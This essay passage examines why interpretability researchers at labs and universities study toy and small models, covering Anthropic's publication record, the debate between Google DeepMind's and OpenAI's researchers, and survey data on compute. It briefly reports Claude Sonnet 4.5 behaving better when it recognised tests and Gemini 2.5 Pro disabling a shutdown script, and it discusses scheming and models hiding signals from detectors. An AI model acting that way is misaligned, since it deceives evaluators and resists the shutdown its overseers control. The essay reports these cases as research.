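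Replication is partly a scientific reason for choosing small models, because a result is more trustworthy when other people can check it. It can also be a budget reason when those people have limited compute. OpenAI's researchers had their readers' budgets in mind when they pointed out that anyone with a single GPU could reproduce their grokking experiments. That advantage would largely disappear if everyone had free compute, but it doesn't depend on OpenAI's own spending limits.

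### Habits from university

Many lab researchers trained at universities, where four GPUs is a typical allowance. They may have learned there which questions suit small networks, how to analyse those networks and what reviewers expect, and may have kept the same methods after joining a company. Joint projects with universities can also lead to small models if a doctoral student designs experiments to fit the university's hardware and the lab's researchers see no need to change them.

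Habit may explain minor decisions, though it is hard to detect in any one paper. Turner and colleagues stopped training the tiny transformer after a preset number of steps, even though its loss was still falling. Ten times as many steps would have cost about four cents at the prices used above, and they give no reason for the limit in the appendix.

Comparing researchers would tell us more about whether habit matters. If it does, people who come from university groups should use smaller networks than colleagues who have always worked in industry, even when both study the same question and have the same access to GPUs. The difference should shrink the longer the former academics stay. A researcher who builds a toy model after leading studies of production models probably isn't doing so out of habit.

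## What labs study as their options grow, and why they disagree

If lab researchers used toy models only because they couldn't use larger ones, toy models should have disappeared from their papers as the labs grew richer. Anthropic's interpretability team has published research on one website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, since December 2021, which provides a useful public record for checking this.

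### Counting papers by model size

The count below covers every paper or research note about trained networks listed up to 6 July 2026 in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed. It leaves out monthly updates, essays, software tools, teaching material and links to other sites. Each paper counts once, under the largest model it studied, according to its title, the relay's summary or, for papers covered in earlier sections, its own text. The count also includes the 2026 study of a one-layer transformer, which is missing from the relay.

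| Year | Toy model, or one or two layers | Larger research model | Claude | Model not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2026 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Through the end of 2023, four of the five papers whose model is known studied only models with at most two layers. Since then, three of nine have done so, and the other six studied Claude. Anthropic still published work on small models after it had learned to study its production models.

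Nine of the 11 papers with unnamed models date from 2024 or later, so the number of small-model papers since then is very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 3 of 18, if all nine studied Claude, to 12 of 18, if all nine used tiny networks. The number is probably nearer to 3, because the nine include titles such as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

The count also covers only what one team chose to publish, and an informal note counts as much as a long paper. Sorting by the largest model used hides some work on small models. For example, the 2022 induction-head study appears under "larger research model", although its strongest evidence came from small networks without MLPs.

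### From one layer to Claude and back

Anthropic's researchers could study large models from the beginning. On the day they published their framework for one- and two-layer transformers, they also released a description of Garcon, which is listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* as their tooling for interpretability on large models. Three months later they published the induction-head study, which covered both small and large models, and six months after that they published the paper on toy models of superposition.

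Their work on features then moved from small models to large ones, as they had hoped. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained in May that the team was concentrating on superposition as a foundation for larger goals, which he described. That October, the team extracted features from a one-layer transformer, and by May 2024 it had done the same with Claude 3 Sonnet. The one-layer model was a step towards finding features in a production model.

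In March 2025 the team published its study of the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2026 it reported that representations of emotion concepts influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes, and trained Claude to describe its internal state in words. A toy model would hardly have worked for these studies, since a network that only does modular addition has no concept of an emotion.

Research on interference weights took the opposite route, from a production model to smaller ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team had traced the features behind one output at a time. Olah and colleagues say they worked this way mainly to avoid interference weights. They came to see these weights as a central obstacle to describing a model's connections in general, and in July 2025 they built a toy model to study them. The one-layer transformer followed in 2026. According to *Characterizing interference weights in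 a tiny language model*, the researchers hoped that a harmful connection between two tokens would convince colleagues regardless of their views on how to extract features.

Olah (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, also returns to the oldest work on the thread, the 2021 framework. He revisits it in terms of features, which the team could not extract when it wrote the original paper. Anthropic's researchers have therefore used their improved methods both to study Claude and to reconsider small models.

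### Google DeepMind's case for starting with large models

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team's priority is to ensure a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Each project should therefore serve a concrete goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. It should also have a "proxy task", a measurable test on a current model that shows whether the researchers are making progress.

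The team allows for open-ended exploration but recommends doing it in a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that resembles future AI systems in important ways. Its examples include models that reason at length before answering and deployed models that deceive their users. It excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and constructed model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw. The team thinks these are so artificial that a researcher can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that such projects can be great, but holds them to a higher standard, requiring a convincing goal and proxy task from the start.

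The team still sees value in some artificial models. It praises an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Like many toy models, that model organism was valuable because somebody knew the right answer.

One of the team's main reasons for changing course was that large models had become more interesting. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the tests ran. This made the model less inclined to treat the situation as a test, and it then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,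 a talk he gave the day after his team's announcement, Nanda said researchers could not have studied such behaviour empirically a year earlier.

The other main reason was disappointment, especially with sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features. Nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be, so the team could learn little from better scores about whether the method was useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were more helpful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model has learned facts about a particular person.

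Simple methods sometimes worked better than the team expected. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. Examining the internals of such a large model was expensive, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini appeared confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied.

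### Do small models mislead?

The team bases its case on the claims that capable models now show important behaviour that researchers can study directly, that findings from small models often fail to generalise, that research should pay off within about ten years, and that complete reverse engineering probably won't become practical for frontier models.

The evidence for the claim about capable models is strong. No one could have found out why Gemini disabled the script by studying modular addition. But even as large models show new behaviour, toy models remain just as useful for studying mechanisms that small and large models might share, such as superposition.

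Findings from small models only sometimes generalise. The regular polygons in Anthropic's 2022 toy networks describe features in real text poorly, but induction heads occur in models thousands of times larger than those in which researchers first described them. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the algorithms in language models, and the types of component that carry them out, tend to recur as models grow, although the circuits get larger. This evidence comes from ordinary language models, so it supports studying GPT-2 small more than it supports studying networks trained on invented tasks.

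Anthropic first demonstrated superposition clearly in a toy model, and Google DeepMind also names it as a topic that has remained relevant for years and across architectures. The risk of studying a quirk is therefore a good reason to check toy results on larger models, but a weaker reason to avoid toy models.

Some findings from small models have also had practical uses. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Anthropic's researchers found those heads in two-layer networks without this application in mind, and a two-week limit on exploration, like the one Google DeepMind's team now sets, might have stopped them.

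A commenter on the announcement makes a similar point about planning for results within ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. These examples are selective, since we hear less about open-ended research that led nowhere. Google DeepMind's researchers grant that undirected science may produce the most important breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They argue only that the field does too much of it now. That claim is hard to verify, and they admit they can't easily tell whether complete reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

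Their doubts about complete reverse engineering are better founded. They see no sign that methods for building interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier models, and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which need a lot of compute, are consistent with this. Another difficulty, which better hardware would not solve, is self-repair. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, the rest compensates, which can make an important part look unimportant.

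### Gao's case for understanding small models completely

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who co-wrote the paper on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). He compares this to finding a software bug by inspecting the program's internal state with a debugger instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output.

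The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates his point. Misaligned behaviour rose when researchers subtracted the signal for being tested, but that signal might also have contained something related to misalignment, and removing that could have caused the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but thinks it unlikely here. A full account of the mechanism would settle the matter. Gao and his colleagues came close to such an account in a small sparse model, where they used a circuit to predict that the model would misjudge long nested lists. No one knows whether this could be done for scheming.

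Gao's other main argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if researchers know why it works. This is plausible, but knowledge of a small model has to carry over to systems that differ in both size and design. The evidence that circuits recur across sizes addresses the difference in size but not the difference in design.

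Gao also believes that progress toward full understanding is measurable. One possible test replaces a feature's activations with values predicted from a written explanation of the feature. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, but it also means that nobody knows how far away full understanding is. Weaker tests can also reward the wrong thing, as Drori's compact but unfaithful circuits show. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites those circuits as a warning against judging circuits only by size and loss.

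Gao illustrates recent progress by comparing his team's work with a circuit that researchers published in 2022 for a simple language task. That circuit included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLPs. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is harder because the older circuit came from an ordinary model, while OpenAI trained the newer models to have simple circuits. He guesses, though, that his team's techniques could be extended to existing models.

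Gao's claim that understanding small models helps researchers understand larger ones matters most for the choice of model size. If researchers had a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, they might find patterns that recur throughout it and use them to design a more efficient method for interpreting GPT-2. The first method would then have been worth developing even if it could never work on frontier models. So far, no step of this plan has been completed. Gao and colleagues already have trouble keeping larger sparse models interpretable, and no one has shown that lessons from one size solve this problem at the next. Gao says that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible, but he thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

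### The discussion that followed

A commenter on Gao's post questions what "full understanding" means, since a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If the goal is only a more reliable answer than simpler methods give, the commenter sees little reason to call it ambitious. The one-layer transformer supports this objection because it has millions of useful connections between its tokens and features.

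The same commenter likes most of the projects Gao describes and suspects that they would recommend similar research. Another commenter supports continuing such projects because a model may learn to hide an internal signal if developers use it to detect bad behaviour and train against it. Methods based on deeper understanding might be harder to evade and could help developers correct the cause of the behaviour. This commenter would call a project promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, so a toy model wouldn't need to produce a useful tool this year.

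A third proposal, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, came later in December and recommends training AI assistants to interpret other models. In one design, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder has to answer questions about the model from that list alone. The assistant improves with more data and compute, which gives researchers a reason to prefer large models and training runs. The approach leaves open how to check the assistant's answers when nobody knows the truth, although its supporters propose tests such as having the assistant predict what happens when someone alters the model.

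Research at both extremes of size continued in 2026 despite the debate. *AlgZoo*, a January post that links to Gao's essay, is about uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, according to its subtitle. This suggests that small size alone does not make a network easy to understand.

Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders, the method that had disappointed Google DeepMind. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them valuable for characterising safety-related behaviour in Anthropic's models, but complain that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. They tried averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before extracting features. An AI judge preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time, although they were worse for telling one turn from another (74% accuracy, compared with 95%). The researchers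 tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, even though Anthropic has far larger ones. They used autoencoders to explore unexpected behaviour, which Google DeepMind's team still recommends, so the two labs disagree less about the method than its contrasting reputations suggest.

### Similar resources, different aims

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have roughly similar amounts of computing power by Epoch AI's estimates, and staff at both can study their lab's frontier models. Yet Gao at OpenAI wants to understand small models completely, while Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants most projects to start with capable ones. This suggests that budget doesn't determine model size, although the two teams' shares of that computing power may differ. Neither side presents its position as a response to a shortage. Google DeepMind acknowledges its access to frontier models and plentiful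 compute, and says it has largely left these advantages out of its argument.

Their aims explain the difference better. A researcher who wants to know exactly how a network carries out a task needs one simple enough to analyse in full. Someone studying why Gemini resists a shutdown has to work on Gemini itself, but may be able to fix the problem with only a partial explanation. Both groups ultimately want advanced AI to be safe, but they differ in their immediate goals and in how long they are willing to wait for results.

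Researchers' aims alone don't determine the size of the models they study, however. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the goal of interpretability as something like a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal how an AI model works. This is at least as ambitious as Gao's goal, yet most of Anthropic's recent papers that name the model they study are about Claude. People who share an ambition can still disagree about whether to perfect methods on small models or improve rough methods on large ones.

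Habit seems to matter less, since Nanda helped write Anthropic's 2021 framework for tiny transformers and now advises most researchers to start elsewhere. His team's announcement thanks Rohin Shah for being right about many of its points long before the team was. Shah co-wrote Google DeepMind's grokking study, so a researcher can evidently hold pragmatic views and still see value in a well-chosen toy model.

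These positions belong to individual researchers and teams, and shouldn't be read as lab policy. Gao says in the comments that his post is a personal opinion and may not represent OpenAI's interpretability team. Google DeepMind's researchers say they have a lot of autonomy and were not trying to prove their usefulness to Google. At Anthropic, Lindsey's group explores new Claude models while some of their colleagues measure single connections in a one-layer transformer. The labs' example therefore shows that well-informed researchers with access to large models can reasonably choose small ones, though they may not agree on when to do so.

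### Which kind of idealization fits the record?

Anthropic's record is hard to reconcile with a Galilean account in which researchers use small models because they lack compute. The largest model in its 2022 induction-head study was about 4,500 times as large as its 2026 one-layer transformer.

The Galilean account works much better if the obstacle is a lack of methods. Anthropic's researchers moved from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet once they could extract features from both. Their return to one layer also fits this account, because their most accurate measurements of interference weights were impractical on larger models. They hope these measurements will help researchers recognise a better way of dividing up a network, and they want less computationally demanding versions for frontier models. They therefore seem to expect to stop relying on the small model.

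Some of the labs' simplifications are still minimalist. The 2021 framework on the Transformer Circuits Thread leaves out biases and layer normalization mainly for clarity, on the grounds that researchers can fold most of their effect into the other weights. Adding them back would lengthen the equations without changing the explanation much. The toy models of superposition and interference have a more lasting justification, because their answers are known and researchers can use them to check whether a method works.

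The overall trend toward studying Claude therefore fits Galilean idealization better, with limited methods as the main obstacle to studying larger models. Minimalist reasons help explain why researchers still use toy models. A method that could measure every connection in Claude would make it easier to tell the two kinds of reasons apart. Researchers with only Galilean reasons would then have little use for a one-layer transformer, but those who wanted to test the method itself would still need a network whose workings they already knew.

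## What follows for researchers with little compute

Researchers at the labs have good scientific reasons for studying some of their toy models. A doctoral student with four GPUs might study an equally small network for the same reasons, or because she couldn't train anything larger. We can't infer which from the lab researchers' motives.

### Causes and justifications

The cause of a choice is whatever led the researcher to make it, such as a tight budget, a supervisor's advice or habit. Its justification is the reason that studying a network of that size can answer the research question. Philosophers of science often trace this distinction to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 separated how scientists arrive at an idea from how they defend it. A student may choose modular addition only because her GPUs can't handle a bigger task, and it may still be the best task for her question. A lab researcher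 with enough compute for any model may pick a toy model that can't be used to answer his question.

A paper's value as evidence depends on the justification. Suppose the student and the lab researcher train identical networks, run the same tests and get the same results. Their papers then support the same conclusions equally well. A standard measure of how strongly a result supports a claim is the likelihood ratio,

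P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false),

and the researcher's budget appears in neither term.

How strongly a small-network result supports a claim depends on the claim. Suppose researchers find a mechanism in a small network, and the claim is that production models use it too. If the claim is true, the chance of finding the mechanism in the small network might be 90%. If it is false, the chance might still be 60%, because small networks can use methods that large ones don't. The finding is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to only 60%. The same finding is almost conclusive evidence for the weaker claim that training can produce the mechanism.

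A shortage of compute can still make a paper worse. A student who has only enough compute for one training run doesn't know whether her result depends on the random starting point. If she can't test a larger model, she may be tempted to assume that her result would hold in one. But readers can spot both problems in the paper without knowing how much compute she had.

Frontier labs' use of toy models mainly shows that experts who could use larger models consider toy models good tools for certain questions, such as whether a method finds features that are known in advance. A student can cite this as a reason to use a toy model only if she is working on one of those questions.

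### What the data show about academics' choices

Scientists as a whole use much smaller models than AI developers build. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tracked 1,629 foundation models through more than half a million papers from all the sciences. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists used or adapted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, compared with just over a quarter of the models that developers built that year. The average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model in scientific use. In 2015, the average model in use was 5.4 times as large as the average new one.

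Trišović and colleagues call the cost and technical demands of large models a "plausible explanation", but they didn't test it, and their data suggest other explanations. Vision models, which tend to be smaller than language models, made up nearly half of all use in 2024. In every field, scientists also tended to use models at least three years old, from a time when models were smaller. A biologist who sorts microscope images with an old network may not need a new one. Most of these scientists were applying AI rather than studying it, so the figures provide little evidence about AI researchers.

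We know more about what hardware AI researchers use than about why they use it. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models most often used Meta's openly available Llama models, followed by OpenAI's GPT models. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining, and these reported more GPUs than the rest. Chen and colleagues found that papers on AI agents and code reported more computing capacity than papers on syntax or sentiment analysis. A researcher who studies syntax may use little hardware because syntax needs little, or she may have chosen syntax because she had little hardware.

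Hardware also explains little of a paper's influence. In Chen and colleagues' data, papers with ten times the capacity ranked only about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations, and most highly cited papers were not in the top fifth by capacity. Academics can evidently do influential work on modest hardware, although citations don't show whether a model's size suited the question.

Surveys give more direct evidence of researchers' reasons, but the most relevant ones are old. In July 2021, Lee, Puerto and colleagues questioned 312 natural language processing researchers for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Of these, 57% said that a lack of compute had kept them from running experiments important to a project in the previous year.

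*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. Over the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because of insufficient compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. The researchers who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough, according to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the survey.

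A shortage of compute therefore affects many projects, but these answers don't show how often it determines model size. A researcher who revises a project for lack of compute may keep the same model and train it fewer times. Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed in 2024 apparently wanted to run more expensive experiments, but they might add a large model to a study without giving up the small one.

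Surveys can also miss the effects of earlier shortages. In the AIhub interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggest that academics with little compute have already settled into subfields and projects that need less of it. For example, a researcher might have taken up toy models as a student because her group had one GPU, and now be an expert on them. Free compute wouldn't change her choice today, since her skills and her question would stay the same, so her choice is not, strictly speaking, compute-driven, even though a shortage caused it.

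No one can count the experiments that academics never attempt. Khandelwal and colleagues write that academic groups often give up on controlled experiments that involve pretraining. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its training objective, and controlled experiments showed only years later that the objective deserved less credit.

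Some researchers explain their choice of model in their papers. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort statements by type from the "Limitations" sections of 16,067 papers. The papers were published from 2020 to 2025 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading language-processing conferences that now require such a section. One type concerns model scale, and it includes statements from researchers who used only models under eight billion parameters for computational reasons.

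Such statements are direct evidence that limited compute drove some choices, but they are a one-sided sample, because a researcher who thinks a small network is the right tool has no reason to list it as a limitation. A model with just under eight billion parameters is also about 40,000 times as large as a toy transformer with 200,000.

None of these studies asked researchers whether they would use a different size of model for the same question if compute were free. The closest surveys date from 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the data on model sizes end in 2024. These sources can't show what share of academics' small models is due to limited compute, and they provide even less evidence about toy models in particular.

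### Small pretrained models need a different defence

The labs' example is a better argument for toy models than for small pretrained models such as GPT-2 small and Pythia. Nobody knows which features GPT-2 small ought to contain, so researchers can't check a method against the right answer. They can't measure all its connections either. If compute scales as it does for Anthropic's one-layer transformer, removing every virtual weight from a model with 124 million parameters would take about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over four times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. GPT-2 small's 12 layers would add to this. These models also can't reason through a long problem or detect that someone is testing them, which is partly why Google DeepMind's team advises against them.

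A lack of compute doesn't explain every use of small models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it fits on one RTX 3090, a desktop GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Khandelwal and colleagues give the card's 2024 price as $1,300. But running the larger model takes about 56 times as much compute per token as running GPT-2 small, so an analysis that takes a day on GPT-2 small would take about eight weeks. A researcher could still use the larger model for a few thousand runs, but may not be able to test every component.

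The best reason to use a small pretrained model is that many other researchers already use the same one. Several groups have published circuits, sparse autoencoders and software for GPT-2 small, so a newcomer can compare her results with theirs. For example, the older circuit that Leo Gao used to illustrate his team's progress came from GPT-2 small. If every group used its own model, researchers couldn't easily tell whether a disagreement came from the models or the methods.

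Pythia also lets researchers find out when a circuit formed and what text the model had been trained on by then. It includes models of many sizes, all trained on the same public text in the same order, with 154 public snapshots of each. The labs have released no comparable snapshots or training data for Claude, Gemini or GPT-4.

These models are also useful for checking toy results, because they were trained on ordinary text. If a finding from an artificial task doesn't hold even in GPT-2 small, it may well be a product of the task, unless there is reason to think it appears only in larger models.

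Researchers at the labs have used small pretrained models even when they had larger ones. Anthropic's study of induction heads included observations of GPT-2. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A year later its researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, and released the ones for GPT-2 small. Saving compute can't be the whole reason they used the small model, since they also studied GPT-4. Being able to share the results was probably part of it. Outside the labs, 76% of the researchers Lee and colleagues surveyed said their work would benefit if developers released small versions of models alongside large ones.

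However, researchers who all study the same few models may end up learning about the peculiarities of one model. Sharkey and colleagues observe that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research has used three model families, one of them based on GPT, and that it is unclear how far the findings generalise. Induction heads, for example, seem to work differently in GPT-2 than in Anthropic's two-layer transformers.

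Small language models can also behave differently from large ones. In *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints*, Bhatti (2025) started with a linear next-token predictor and added components step by step until it became a multi-layer transformer. Each version was trained on small collections of text, including Shakespeare. Rotary embeddings, a way of representing token order that works well in large models, didn't necessarily help in these small ones. Findings from small models may likewise fail to carry over to large ones.

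In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford urges the field to analyse problems that matter "rather than choosing only toy problems". Someone who uses a toy model to test a method can reply that no other model has a known answer. Someone who uses GPT-2 small needs a different reason, such as comparing results with earlier work. Someone who uses Pythia might need to follow training from start to finish. If any language model would do, a larger open one is usually the better choice.

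### Three studies from outside the labs

We can judge a study by asking what its small model makes possible, whether unlimited compute would change the choice of model, and what result in a larger model would refute the study's claim. The answers can differ widely even among good studies.

The work on modular addition is a clear case of choosing a small model for scientific reasons. Neel Nanda and colleagues, then working independently or at the University of California, Berkeley, reverse engineered the Fourier-based method that a one-layer transformer used for the task. They knew the right answer to every possible sum and could check their formula for the method against the network's weights and outputs. Free compute might have let them do more training runs, but a larger network for the same task would only have given them more weights to read.

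No result in a larger model could refute their claim about how this network adds. A broader claim, that language models do ordinary sums the same way, would be easy to refute. Anthropic's researchers found evidence against the broader claim when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. One pathway estimates the sum, and another works out the last digit.

Muckatira and colleagues seem to have used small models because of limited compute when they searched for a form of grokking in language models. Their models had at most 130 million parameters. Their grammar test, which checks for a delay on phrases that had not appeared in the training text, would work on a model of any size, as long as the researchers could search that text. The small size reduced the compute needed for training, but it didn't provide a known answer or a circuit that someone could read in full. Their question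 is about language-model pretraining in general, so if compute were not a constraint, the obvious next step would be to train much larger models.

That judgement rests on the study's design, not on anything the researchers said about their budget. Their result is still evidence of a delay in small models, but for large models it is a prediction. The prediction would fail if models with billions of parameters learned the grammar equally early on both kinds of phrase.

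*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks when a claim about the mechanisms of one language model should also hold for another. To test some of its ideas, the paper tracks attention heads that attend to the previous token, like those that induction heads rely on, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained several times from different random starting points. Within each size, these heads developed in very similar ways from one run to the next. The main stages also matched closely across sizes, though their timing differed somewhat.

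The small size made the repeated runs possible. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that ten runs of Pythia-410M would take 120 days on four A100s, while ten runs of Pythia-6.9B would take more than four and a half years. The author didn't have to train the small models himself, because others had already trained and released them, but their budget limited the sizes he could study. With free compute, he would have good reason to add larger models and keep the small ones, since finding out whether a mechanism develops similarly across sizes requires studying more than one size. Compute therefore explains the upper limit on size but not the use of small models. If these heads developed at unrelated times, or not at all, in repeated runs of a much larger model, the pattern would not extend to models of that size.
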